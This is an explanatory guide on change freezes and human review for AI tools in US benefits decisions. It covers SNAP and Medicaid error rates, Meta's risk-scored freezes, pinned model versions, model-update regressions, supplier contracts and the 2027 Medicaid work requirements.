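# Change freezes and human review for high-risk AI in benefits decisions

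## How a benefits decision uses AI, and where the two controls act

Public agencies in the United States decide who receives food assistance, health coverage and disability payments, and a growing number use artificial intelligence for part of that work. The software copies wages from pay stubs, answers applicants' questions, or sorts cases by how likely they are to contain a mistake. A wrong output can leave a family without grocery money, so agencies use controls such as change freezes and human review. A change freeze is a set period in which nobody may alter a live system except under stated exceptions. In human review, a person checks what the software produces. If that person must act on an output before it affects anyone, the system has a human in the loop.

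Both controls are easiest to follow in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps. More than 37 million people received SNAP benefits in March 2026, according to preliminary federal figures in WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). State agencies run the program and decide each case. The federal government sets most of the rules and has so far paid the full cost of benefits.

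### One application, from submission to appeal

A hypothetical cashier with two children earns $620 every two weeks. She fills in a benefits application, uploads her pay stubs and lease, and answers questions in an interview. AI may have played a part before she started. Some states are rolling out chatbots that answer eligibility questions about Medicaid, the public health coverage program for people on low incomes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. A bad answer at this point is hard to find later because someone who is told she earns too much may never apply, and then the agency has no case file to check.

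Next, an extraction tool finds the employer, dates and gross pay in the images she uploaded. It either enters them in the agency's eligibility system or suggests them to a worker who does the data entry. Suppose the tool copies the $620 correctly but records it as weekly pay instead of two-weekly pay. Agencies commonly convert wages to a monthly figure by multiplying weekly pay by 4.3 and two-weekly pay by 2.15. The system now lists the cashier's income as $2,666 a month instead of $1,333.

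Conventional software usually applies the eligibility rules, without AI. SNAP's formula excludes 20% of earnings and reduces the monthly benefit by 30 cents for each dollar of net income, so the extra $1,333 lowers the cashier's benefit by about $320 a month, and by more if she claims a deduction for high housing costs. The mistake is easy to miss partly because the arithmetic is correct.

A caseworker then reviews the file and makes a preliminary decision. The agency may give the worker an AI assistant that answers policy questions, such as whether a student's wages count, or a tool that proposes a decision for the worker to accept or change. Some states add a preauthorization review, a second check of the case before the agency issues benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes the typical reviewer as an experienced colleague who checks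 selected parts of the case, such as income, and returns it to the original caseworker if something is wrong.

Finally, the agency sends the cashier a notice of its decision, and she can ask for a hearing if she disagrees. She is the last check on the weekly-pay mistake, but only if she can tell from the notice what went wrong and has time to contest it.

### Scores, flags and proposals

Agencies don't have the staff to double-check every detail of every case, so they use AI to decide where reviewers should look. They can do this with risk scores or discrepancy flags, which have different weaknesses.

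A risk model learns from cases that auditors have already checked and estimates how likely each new case is to contain an error. The model Chohlas-Wood simulated uses household size, income, deductions, housing costs, the size of the benefit and the time since the household's last approval. It only ranks cases, so a reviewer who opens the top one still has to search for an error, and there may not be one. Nevada has bought monthly scores of this kind from the software company SAS, whose system also ranks cases by the dollars at stake, according to the company's press release (SAS, 2026).

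To flag discrepancies, a language model compares the documents in the file with what the caseworker entered and points to a specific mismatch. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan's case-reading tool, MiCARA, looks for inconsistencies before approval. A flag could well catch the cashier's error, since the dates on her pay stubs are two weeks apart, but it could not catch a second job she never mentioned, because nothing in the file would point to one. A risk score might still move that case up the queue.

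In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, review by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined scores with flags. That figure depends heavily on the main assumptions. The simulated AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, and 80% of its flags are real. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes and fixes a real error 80% of the time, while checking one category of a case without a flag takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. Combined review kept its advantage across a wide range of other values, but the paper describes AI's effectiveness at finding SNAP errors as largely unproven.

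Tools that propose or set a result affect applicants most directly. Florida's legislature told its benefits agency to hire a vendor for "identifying and correcting erroneous determinations" with machine learning, as quoted in WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026). The quoted wording doesn't specify who makes the corrections. Arkansas went further and used an algorithm to determine Medicaid home-care benefits, and thousands of residents lost hours of care. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued over it, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

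According to Blake, officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that their tools assist caseworkers and do not replace them. Michigan has particular reason to say so, since its earlier MiDAS system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. But these officials are describing who has the authority to decide, which does not show how much checking caseworkers do. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They are also capable of underreliance, which means rejecting or ignoring AI outputs that are correct.

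### What each control can do alone

A freeze governs when the system may change. A reviewer governs whether one output takes effect.

During a freeze, the agency's staff do not change the tool's instructions, thresholds or rules. The supplier must not change the model either, so the agency needs a pinned version, a model fixed to one named release that the supplier cannot replace without the agency's action. Changes wait for a change window, a set period in which the agency allows them, usually when staff are present to watch. If a change goes badly, staff perform a rollback, which returns the system to its previous working version.

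Suppose the cashier's agency imposes a freeze while the weekly-pay mistake is already in its extraction tool. The tool stays unchanged, so every applicant whose pay stub has the same layout loses money until the freeze ends or someone invokes an exception. In the meantime, a person has to look at the cashier's pay stub to correct her case.

Without a freeze, the same agency could send out wrong decisions even with excellent reviewers. One Tuesday night, the supplier replaces the model behind the discrepancy flags, and the new version misses mismatches in housing costs. The reviewers see only flagged cases, so on Wednesday their queue is slightly shorter and every case in it looks normal, while the cases with housing mistakes go out unreviewed. Even careful reviewers wouldn't catch these mistakes. A freeze with a pinned version would have blocked the swap, or at least required someone to approve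 it.

Such changes can be deliberate. SAS says Nevada's model will keep training on each month's new data, and presents this as a benefit. It may well be one, but the model that ranks cases in March may then differ from the one that ranked them in February. Someone at the agency has to decide whether that is acceptable and who checks the new model.

### Who bears a mistake

The cashier's error was an underpayment. If the wrong figure had put her over the income limit, the error would have been a wrongful denial. If the tool had recorded her weekly pay as pay for two weeks, it would have been an overpayment. These errors affect different people, and the main federal measure of accuracy does not cover all three.

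| Mistake | What happens | Who bears it | Counts in the payment error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial | An eligible household gets nothing | The household | No |
| Underpayment | An eligible household gets too little | The household | Yes |
| Overpayment | A household gets too much, or gets benefits it does not qualify for | Taxpayers, then the household if the agency reclaims the money | Yes |

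Axios reports that people who wrongly lose benefits can go months without compensation, even if they regain eligibility. A reviewer who approves an overpayment may also hurt the family, which can end up owing the money back, since federal rules allow agencies to reclaim it even when the agency made the mistake.

The payment error rate is the dollars overpaid plus the dollars underpaid, as a percentage of all benefits issued. A state that issues $100 million, overpays $7 million and underpays $2 million has a rate of 9%. To estimate the rate, state auditors draw a random sample of SNAP households each month. They re-examine each file, interview the household again and work out what it should have received. Chohlas-Wood explains that an error counts only if it exceeds a tolerance, which was $56 in fiscal 2024.

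The table says "No" because auditors sample only households receiving SNAP, which excludes any household the agency turned away. Agencies measure wrongful denials separately, and a finance commentator whom Blake quotes points out that a state could improve its payment error rate while an eligible family goes without benefits. This is a serious gap for anyone judging an AI tool by its effect on that rate, because a tool that made caseworkers too quick to deny could look like a success.

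### Why states are buying these tools now

The national SNAP payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, according to federal data in KCUR's *States may soon owe millions of dollars for SNAP* (2026). The rate does not measure fraud, and the errors are largely unintentional, according to the same article. For decades the federal government bore most of the expense of a high rate. Under H.R. 1, the 2025 tax and spending law that supporters call the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, states with rates of 6% or more will begin paying part of the benefits in October 2027: 5% of the cost if the rate is between 6% and 8%, 10% if it is between 8% and 10%, and 15% above that. Only nine states were below 6% in fiscal 2025. For the first year, a state may use its fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2026 rate. Missouri, at 8.7% in 2025, would owe 10% of its benefit costs unless its 2026 rate is better, WTOP News calculates.

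States with the highest rates, above roughly 13.3%, are an odd exception. They do not start paying until fiscal 2029 or 2030, a concession that KCUR attributes to efforts to win Senate votes.

States want this software because it could save them far more than it costs. Nevada has spent about $1 million on its scoring system, by Blake's account, and SAS puts the penalty the state is trying to avoid at $52 million. With that much at stake, a tool can look like a reasonable bet even without strong evidence that it works. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product, and Florida's legislature approved $4 million for its own project. Workload is another reason. Axios reports that stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks arrive in 2027, and that states are giving some of the extra tasks to AI.

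There is little evidence so far that the tools work. Marketplace, the public radio program, calls them untested. SAS says that Nevada's caseworkers found $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months, but that figure comes from the vendor, leaves out underpayments, and doesn't include how many cases workers investigated without finding an error. WLRN suggests that Florida's effort backfired, citing a rise in the state's unofficial error rate to 14.61%. That rate covers cases through May 2026, and the state signed its AI contract on September 11, so it can't be used to judge whether the tool helps or hurts.

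A state may still have to pay even if its tool works, because the rate comes from a sample. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, find that states' shares will vary considerably from year to year by chance alone. A state near a threshold could improve its decisions and still end up in a more expensive bracket.

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not delayed the October 2027 start, but it was still negotiating whether to do so in the farm bill, the large package of agriculture and food law. In August, a version with a one-year delay failed in the Senate Agriculture Committee, where Democrats wanted two years, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Farm Bill proposal fails in U.S. Senate ag committee* (2026). The committee approved a bill on September 16, according to IBTimes UK's *I Could Lose My Market* (2026), and the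 House had passed its own in April. The committee's bill would delay the payments by one year and later raise the top share from 15% to 20%, according to the Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, which opposes any delay. In *Clock is ticking on Farm Bill 2.0*, Wyant (2026) described lawmakers on December 4 as still racing to pass the bill, with SNAP funding among the disputes. Democrats take over both chambers in January, and 21 state attorneys general have asked them to repeal the cost-sharing or postpone it by at least two years, according to KJZZ's *Mayes, coalition of attorneys general ask incoming lawmakers to stop further SNAP*. A delay is quite possible, but it would be risky for an agency to plan around one.

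### An invented agency

Real agencies publish too little data to work through the numbers for review from start to finish, so this example uses an invented agency with invented figures. The agency decides 10,000 SNAP cases a month. An AI tool proposes a result for each case, and 5% of its proposals are wrong.

Each month the tool therefore produces 500 wrong proposals and 9,500 correct ones. Suppose that in one month reviewers correct 300 of the wrong ones. Their catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs shown to them that they correct, is 60%. Suppose they also make 100 false overrides, meaning they change correct proposals into wrong ones. Their override rate, the share of all AI outputs that they change, rightly or wrongly, is 4% (400 of 10,000). The agency ends the month with 300 wrong decisions, including 200 that reviewers missed and 100 that they created.

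The 5% is a share of cases, unlike a payment error rate, which counts dollars and leaves out wrongful denials. A real manager would not know that 500 proposals were wrong, but could estimate the catch rate by adding known mistakes, called seeded errors, to the reviewers' queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

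## Deciding whether to impose a change freeze

A change freeze is worth imposing when making changes during that period would do more harm than delaying them. Agencies have little research to help them judge this. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), who studied freezes at Meta in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, call the literature on the subject scant. Their study and a similar one at Amazon covered ordinary software, not AI systems that help decide people's cases, so applying the results to a benefits agency takes some guesswork.

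A change freeze keeps the version an agency already uses from changing, whereas the AI training pauses reported in 2026 delayed work on future models. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

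### Reasons that apply to any software

The simplest reason to freeze a system is that changes break things. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 5% of the code changes that go live at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, lead to an incident that requires a formal review. Engineers rarely understand every part of a large system, so a change can work where they made it and break something elsewhere. In a benefits agency, someone might rewrite the extraction tool's instructions to handle a new pay-stub layout and find a week later that the tool now misreads an old one. A freeze prevents such failures while it lasts, but it can't prevent outages caused by hardware faults, network problems or a surge in traffic.

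A bad change does more damage when few people are around to notice it or when many people are using the system. Meta freezes its code over Black Friday for both reasons, according to Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*. The invented agency decides about 500 cases each working day. Suppose a bad change raises its share of wrong AI proposals from 5% to 10%, adding 25 wrong proposals a day. If staff notice the next day, they have 25 extra cases to correct. If half the staff are away for the holidays and nobody notices for ten working days, there are 250 extra cases, or 500 if an enrollment period for health coverage has also doubled the caseload.

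Delaying a bad change does not improve it. Mockus and colleagues explain that weekend freezes at Meta mainly postpone an outage until people are at work to fix it. The longer year-end freezes can also give engineers time to make a change safer, but only if someone tells them why it looked risky.

An agency may also freeze a system to find out what went wrong. Suppose denials jump in one county. An investigator would want to rerun last month's cases through the same version to see whether the same denials result. If the supplier replaces the model in the meantime, the denials may stop, and nobody will know what caused them or which past cases to reopen. But the agency shouldn't keep a harmful version running just to study it. It can roll back to an earlier version, or switch the tool off and return to manual work, while keeping a copy of the faulty version and its settings for the investigator.

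### New versions of the model

A supplier's newer model may do the agency's task worse than the old one. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied language models that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. They changed the model version while keeping the instructions the same, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. Updating from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement with the humans from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries. With different instructions, the same update raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. Some model families improved fairly steadily. Random variation probably doesn't explain the swings, since agreement hardly changed when the researchers repeated their runs with several Gemini models.

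An agency that uses AI to read pay stubs has the same problem, even though the task differs from grading search results. Its acceptance test covers only one version of the model with one set of instructions. After an update, the agency does not know how accurate the tool is until someone tests it again.

A better overall score can also hide new mistakes. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In one of their examples, the older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong.

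Suppose an update at the invented agency raises the tool's accuracy from 95% to 96%, with a negative flip rate of 2%. Wrong proposals fall from 500 a month to 400. But 190 of those 400 are for households whose proposals the old version would have got right (2% of the 9,500 it gets right each month). A manager who looks only at the total would see an improvement and have no reason to look for these new errors.

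Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of flipped cases, such as low confidence in the new model's answer or a large disagreement between the versions. No sign worked best across all the tasks and updates they tested, and the models they studied were fairly small. Their methods also require access to a model's inner workings, which suppliers of closed models don't provide. An agency therefore can't count on spotting flipped cases as they arrive. It is safer to keep a pinned version until staff have tested the new one on the agency's own cases.

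### Reviewers have to relearn a changed model

Reviewers learn which mistakes a model tends to make. A reviewer who has often seen the extraction tool confuse weekly and two-weekly pay will check the dates on pay stubs, but may hurry past housing costs because the tool has always read those well. If an update fixes the pay problem but introduces mistakes in housing costs, she may keep checking the pay dates and miss the new mistakes.

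Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied how such updates affect the people who work with a model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter workshop paper, describes one of their experiments. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin labeled objects as defective or not. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its labels would also earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin went wrong, for instance on blue squares, and accept its labels everywhere else.

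Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers switched to a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. Some workers got a version that made mistakes only where the old one had, such as on small blue squares, and they did better than workers who had no update. Others got a version that made mistakes on objects the old one had labeled correctly. They did worse than workers who kept the less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn its mistakes again.

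Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new one preserves, or 100% minus the negative flip rate. They trained models to predict reoffending, credit default and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set gave a better model every time, but with ordinary retraining the compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. They could raise the scores by adding a penalty for new mistakes during training, often with little loss of accuracy at first. An agency whose supplier retrains a model every month, as Nevada's does, could reasonably ask for the compatibility score of each update.

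Workers in the game saw the result of every choice immediately, but a benefits reviewer may never learn whether she was right. She may not have learned the old model's pattern well enough for an update to confuse her, or she may take months to notice that the pattern has changed. That delay is some reason for concern, because *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. A freeze gives reviewers a stable model to learn, but they will still have to relearn when it ends, so the agency should tell them about the update and retest them.

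### What a freeze costs

The UK Ministry of Justice (MOJ) tells teams that build its systems to avoid freezes whenever possible. MOJ's *Avoid code freezes* says they are typically a symptom of low trust in how a team makes changes, or of some past disaster. Teams rush to finish work before the freeze starts and may release it without full testing. More work piles up during the freeze. When it ends, they release a large batch at once, and if something breaks, they have trouble telling which change caused it.

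Emergencies are a bigger worry for a benefits agency. Incidents still happen during a freeze, and staff can fix some of them only by changing the system. They then have to follow an exception procedure they rarely practice. This often happens outside business hours, and they may need a signature from someone on vacation. Suppliers may also ignore a customer's freeze, especially if many customers share the same cloud system.

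MOJ accepts a freeze only if all six of these conditions hold:

- It covers one system, or a small group of closely related systems that one group maintains.
- It lasts a few days at most, preferably outside working hours.
- The team has no other work planned on the system during that time.
- The team has little confidence that it can change the system predictably. In addition, gaining that confidence would take far more effort than the risk of a freeze justifies, or the freeze would allow work that makes such changes possible.
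- The team plans work afterward to reduce or remove the need for future freezes.
- The procedure for exceptions is well documented, and everyone the freeze might affect understands it.

The page was due for review by October 23, 2024, and now carries a warning that it may be out of date. It contains no figures, so its advice is based on experience and argument. The limit of a few days would rule out a freeze lasting a whole enrollment period.

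Its central argument is that small, regular releases are safer than large, rare ones. That seems right for anything an agency can change bit by bit, such as the wording of a form. The argument fits replacing a model less well, because an agency can't adopt a new model in parts. The agency can send a tenth of its cases to the new version first, which limits the damage, but those cases still get the full change.

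A freeze also keeps existing faults in place, such as the weekly-pay mistake. If one case in a hundred at the invented agency has the pay-stub layout that causes this mistake, a one-month freeze without exceptions would leave another 100 households underpaid. The law can also change during a freeze, and a system that still applied the old work requirements in 2027 would produce wrong decisions.

### Meta's risk-scored freeze

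Meta has tried to keep most of a freeze's protection while letting most changes through. It used to block every change during high-risk periods. Engineers objected because many changes, such as those to internal tools, couldn't cause an outage for users. Meta then asked experts in each area to list the folders where changes were most dangerous. Later it began to replace these lists with statistical scores.

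A score estimates how likely a change is to cause a serious outage. Meta records which change triggered each outage, and Mockus and colleagues used a year of those records to fit a logistic regression. This is a standard formula that adds up weighted facts about a change and converts the total into a probability, *p*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the change, and each *b* is a weight that the researchers estimate from past outages. The most informative facts were whether any altered file was involved in an earlier outage, whether the code belonged to a core service, and how many lines the change altered.

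Managers then decide what share of changes to hold back. To hold the riskiest 20%, for example, staff score the changes from the past three to six months and set the cutoff at the score that only a fifth of them exceed. Abreu and colleagues describe holding 5% of changes at weekends and 50% at peak times such as Black Friday. In past data, the riskiest 5% included 18.7% of the changes that caused outages, and the riskiest 50% included 84.6%. A language model that they trained on past outages caught 1.4 times as many of these changes at the 5% level but only slightly more at the 50% level.

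The scores did clearly better than the experts. Mockus and colleagues used past data to compare ways of choosing which 27.3% of changes to hold:

| How Meta chooses the changes to hold | Share of outage-causing changes it would hold |
|---|---|
| At random | 27.3% on average |
| Experts' lists of risky folders | About 38% |
| A score for each file | 56% |
| A score for each change | 60.8% |

Meta used the score for each change during its winter 2023 freeze. It held back 16% of changes and let 5.7% go ahead after the developer gave a reason. Compared with the previous winter's freeze, 42% more changes landed (entered Meta's shared code), yet there were 52% fewer outages, which implies that outages per landed change fell by about two-thirds.

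This is an impressive result, but a comparison of two winters can't show that the score caused it. Meta may also have had better tests, different products or more experienced staff in the second winter. The article gives the fall in outages only as a percentage, so readers can't judge how much of it might be chance. Meta also froze its code in the earlier winter, so the comparison can't show how either freeze would have compared with no freeze. The people who built the system also evaluated it. An experiment that randomly assigned similar teams to different kinds of freeze would be more convincing, but Mockus and colleagues point out that companies rarely run such controlled experiments because a serious outage can cost too much.

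The scores can be misread for a similar reason. In Meta's data, changes with more reviewers caused more outages, probably because engineers ask for more reviewers when a change looks dangerous. Removing reviewers in response would therefore be a mistake.

The score now supports about 20 features at Meta, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026). *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed technology company that has also moved away from blanket holiday freezes toward controls that depend on risk.

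Few benefits agencies could copy this directly. Kurup and colleagues worked with 2,980 changes at Prime Video, 149 of them risky. An agency that makes 20 changes a month, with the same 5% failure rate, would see only about 12 failures a year, probably too few to fit a reliable score. Asking a general-purpose language model to rate each change may not help much either. In the Prime Video team's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, found 78% of the risky changes, but about five of every six changes it flagged were safe. Newer models may do better.

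A score trained on outages would also miss much of what matters in benefits work. A benefits tool can run normally while cutting people's payments in half, and no outage record would show it. Replacing the model might take only one line of code, so a score based on file history and the number of lines changed could well rate the change as safe.

An agency is probably better off sorting changes with simple written rules. It could treat a change as high risk if it involves a new model, new instructions, a different threshold, a revised eligibility rule or a part of the system that has failed before. Such rules resemble Meta's expert lists, which did worse than the scores but better than chance.

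### Choosing a full freeze, a risk-scored freeze or change windows

Whichever option an agency chooses, it should keep a pinned version of the model and accept a new one only after testing it. The rest of the decision can go in this order:

1. **Stop any harm first.** If the live version is producing wrong decisions, perform a rollback or switch the tool off before discussing a freeze.
2. **Write down the reason for a freeze and the date or event that will end it.** Staff absences, a peak in applications, an investigation or a test in progress can justify one. General nervousness about changes can't, and calls for better testing. Without a specific reason, make small changes inside change windows.
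3. **List what must change during the period.** This includes legal changes and repairs to faults that are costing people money. If staff can't finish and test this work beforehand, and can't handle it safely as an exception, rule out a full freeze.
4. **Use a full freeze if the period is short.** A few days is a sensible limit, and MOJ's other conditions are a good check. An investigation may take longer, in which case the freeze should cover only the part under investigation.
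5. **For a longer period, hold only high-risk changes.** Let the others through in change windows. Use a statistical score if the agency has records of many past failures, and written rules if it doesn't.

Suppose the hypothetical agency faces a four-day Thanksgiving weekend, followed by a six-week enrollment period for health coverage that also brings in more SNAP applications. A full freeze over the weekend has little downside, since almost nobody would be there to make changes or watch them. For the next six weeks, the agency holds back high-risk changes and makes the others on Tuesday mornings, when staff can check the first results. The fix for the weekly-pay mistake counts as high risk because it changes the extraction tool's instructions. The agency should still approve it as an exception once staff have tested it, because each week of delay leaves more families short of grocery money.

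## Setting, enforcing and lifting a freeze

A benefits tool's output depends on several parts, and different people control them. Policy staff write the eligibility rules, a supplier runs the model, and a contractor may design the screen where reviewers work. If the agency orders a freeze on "the AI system", each of them has to guess what the order covers. The agency should first list the parts and find out who can change each one.

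### What can change

| Part | Can the agency freeze it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Usually, until the supplier retires it | Pin a named version and bar substitutions in the contract |
| Instructions to the model (the prompt) | Yes, if the agency controls them | Keep them in a file that staff can alter only through the release software |
| Policy documents the tool retrieves | Yes, until the law changes | Point the tool at a dated copy of the library |
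| Decision thresholds | Yes | Remove editing rights from the settings page |
| Eligibility rules | Only until the law changes | Install new rules early, with a start date |
| Incoming data | No | Watch for sudden shifts in the tool's outputs |
| The reviewer's screen | Yes | Include its layout, queue order and default answers in the freeze |

An assistant that answers policy questions usually searches a library of manuals and writes its answer from the passages it finds, so adding a new manual can change its answers even if the model stays the same. The reviewer's screen belongs on the list because a new layout can affect which mistakes reviewers notice.

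Staff adjust some settings so routinely that they don't think of the adjustments as changes. Kern Family Health Care, a California health plan, uses an AI program called Angelica to phone members whose Medicaid coverage is due for renewal. The plan constantly adjusts the program's settings to match its staff's capacity, according to KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns*. Angelica doesn't decide eligibility, and this flexibility may be sensible for phone calls. But constantly adjusting the settings of a tool that ranks or flags cases would undo a freeze.

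Freezing only some of the parts can also fail. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament into 21 topics, testing eight set-ups that differed in features such as the instructions and the examples supplied. Accuracy against human labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up.

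Yorke also simulated a rule that sends an output to a human reviewer if its confidence score is below 0.99. With the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs. With instructions for the model to reason step by step before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9%. At the invented agency, a drop that large would cut the reviewers' queue from 3,600 cases a month to 90, even though the threshold stayed the same. Yorke's software may have caused part of the drop, because it could record a score from before the final answer. But an agency's software could have the same flaw, and freezing only the threshold would not protect against it.

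### Pinned versions and supplier contracts

When a supplier hosts the model, the agency's software requests it by name. If the name is an alias, it refers to whichever release the supplier currently offers under it, so the supplier can replace the model without any change to the agency's software. To pin a version, the agency requests a specific dated or numbered release instead.

Yorke's study shows how an alias can make a comparison unreliable. Yorke ran the eight set-ups in April 2026 and repeated one in September, using an alias both times. Some of the difference between the April and September runs may therefore come from changes to the model, and there is no way to tell how much.

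Even a pinned model may give different outputs for the same case. Yorke ran the default set-up five times on one day, with a setting meant to remove random variation, and pairs of runs still differed on 2.78% of labels on average. If the invented agency's tool varied that much, two runs of the same month's cases would differ on about 278 proposals. Anyone investigating a jump in denials therefore needs the saved outputs from the original run as well as the pinned version.

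A pin lasts only until the supplier retires the version. After that, depending on the service, requests may fail or go to a replacement. The agency should look up the retirement date before it announces a freeze, and move to a tested replacement beforehand if the date falls inside. It should also try to get these terms into the contract:

- The supplier names the exact version and won't substitute another without written approval.
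- It gives enough notice of a retirement for the agency to test a replacement.
- It gives notice of other changes that could affect outputs, such as new content filters.
- It keeps the previous version available for an agreed time after an update, so that a rollback remains possible.
- It holds its subcontractors to the same terms. The company that sells the tool may rent the model from someone else.

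A small agency may lack the bargaining power to get all of this from a large model supplier. At a minimum, it needs the retirement dates and a way to turn off automatic updates.

*Statement 35* of Australia's AI technical standard for government requires agencies to apply change management to AI systems. This typically involves understanding what automatic model updates would mean in live use, "including options to disable". The same wording applies to systems that keep learning while in use, as Nevada's scoring model does. The statement does not require agencies to disable updates, so an agency that understood the risk and left them on could arguably comply. For a tool that affects who gets benefits, it is safer to read the statement as calling for updates to be turned off.

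### What a freeze has to let through

If someone finds a security flaw that exposes applicants' Social Security numbers, waiting until the freeze ends in January to fix it would probably do more harm than the fix could. The agency can approve urgent security fixes in advance if staff run the same test cases before and after each one. A few outputs may differ by chance, so staff should look for a larger change than they see between two runs with no fix between them. The supplier will probably fix its own servers without asking the agency.

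Incoming data keeps changing too. An employer may adopt a new pay-stub layout, or another department may rearrange the wage records it sends. Staff can count the tool's approvals, denials and flags each day. If denials jump when nobody has changed the system, the incoming data is a good first thing to check.

Changes in law are harder to handle because they can require many alterations at once, on a date that the agency doesn't choose.

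### The January 2027 work requirements

The deadline for states to start Medicaid's new work requirements falls in the middle of many year-end freezes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026) sets that deadline at January 1, 2027. Many adults must work or volunteer at least 80 hours a month, or attend school at least half-time, according to Boston 25 News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people*. The requirements cover 44 states, counting Washington, D.C., according to KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law*.

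At the same time, most adults in the affected group will also have to renew their coverage every six months, starting with renewals scheduled on or after January 1, according to *CMS Guidance on 6 Month Redeterminations* from NASDDDS, an association of state disability directors.

On November 13, CMS announced an optional "hold harmless" period. States have until December 11 to choose it, and those that do can wait until July 1 to deny or end coverage over the work requirement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). From January 1, these states must still assess whether each applicant meets the requirement or qualifies for an exclusion, as Home Health Care News' *CMS Offers Option To Delay Medicaid Work Requirements For 6 Months* (2026) explains. The option makes a wrong assessment less harmful, but state agencies still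 have to change their systems.

Suppose the invented agency also handles Medicaid. It plans to hold back high-risk changes from November 30 to January 10 and to freeze all changes over two long weekends, December 24–27 and December 31–January 3. The Medicaid work requirement takes effect during the second freeze.

The requirement affects most of the parts in the table. The eligibility rules need the 80-hour test and its exceptions. The extraction tool may have to read hours as well as pay, and reviewers need to be able to see those hours. If nobody updates the policy library, the assistant will keep giving caseworkers answers based on last year's rules. Staff should test these parts together. Home Health Care News reports that CMS urges states to test the whole process, including data matching, notices and decisions.

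The agency can avoid changing the system over New Year's by installing everything early. On Tuesday, December 15, staff install the new rules with a start date, so that the software applies them only to applications received from January 1. Beforehand, they run made-up applications dated December 31 and January 1 to confirm that each gets the right rules. Because caseworkers will still be finishing December applications in January, staff should keep both the old and new manuals in the policy library, label them by date, and check that the assistant uses the right one. On Monday, January 4, caseworkers check the first results by hand.

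If the state takes the extra time, the agency also needs a setting that stops only denials based on the work requirement. *States have until Dec. 11 to tell CMS they will hold off* (Blessing, 2026) reports that denials for other reasons, such as income, continue during the period. The agency should keep the setting locked through June 30, long after the rest of the freeze has ended, because someone who switched it off by mistake in February could cut eligible people's coverage.

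Blessing reports that Virginia will apply the requirement to new applicants from January 1 but will check current members only at renewals scheduled for March 31 or later. An agency with a similar timetable could install the applicant rules in December and leave the renewal rules until after the freeze.

The law may also change again. A federal court in Boston recently ruled that medically frail people shouldn't be bound by the rules for meeting the requirement, and two Democrats in Congress warned that the question may stay open for months, according to Boston 25 News. The agency should keep its rule on medical frailty as a separate setting so that staff can apply a new ruling without altering anything else.

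Nebraska, which started in May, offers some early evidence about what to test. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state denied 533 people continuing coverage. Only 43 of them had failed to meet the requirement. The other 490 had not sent in enough information to show whether they met it, and nobody knows how many of them were eligible. Still, the figures suggest that the agency should pay particular attention to what its system does when information is missing. It should also check whether the system asks people for proof that state databases already hold.

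### Writing the order and approving exceptions

Before a freeze starts, the agency should issue a written order that lists the parts of the system staff may not change, the start and end times, and the reason. *Freeze deployments*, the documentation for release software from the company Harness, recommends telling everyone on the team the purpose, the duration and any exceptions. It also recommends finishing all necessary tests and confirming that the system is stable before the freeze begins. Without these checks, the agency may freeze a system that has a fault.

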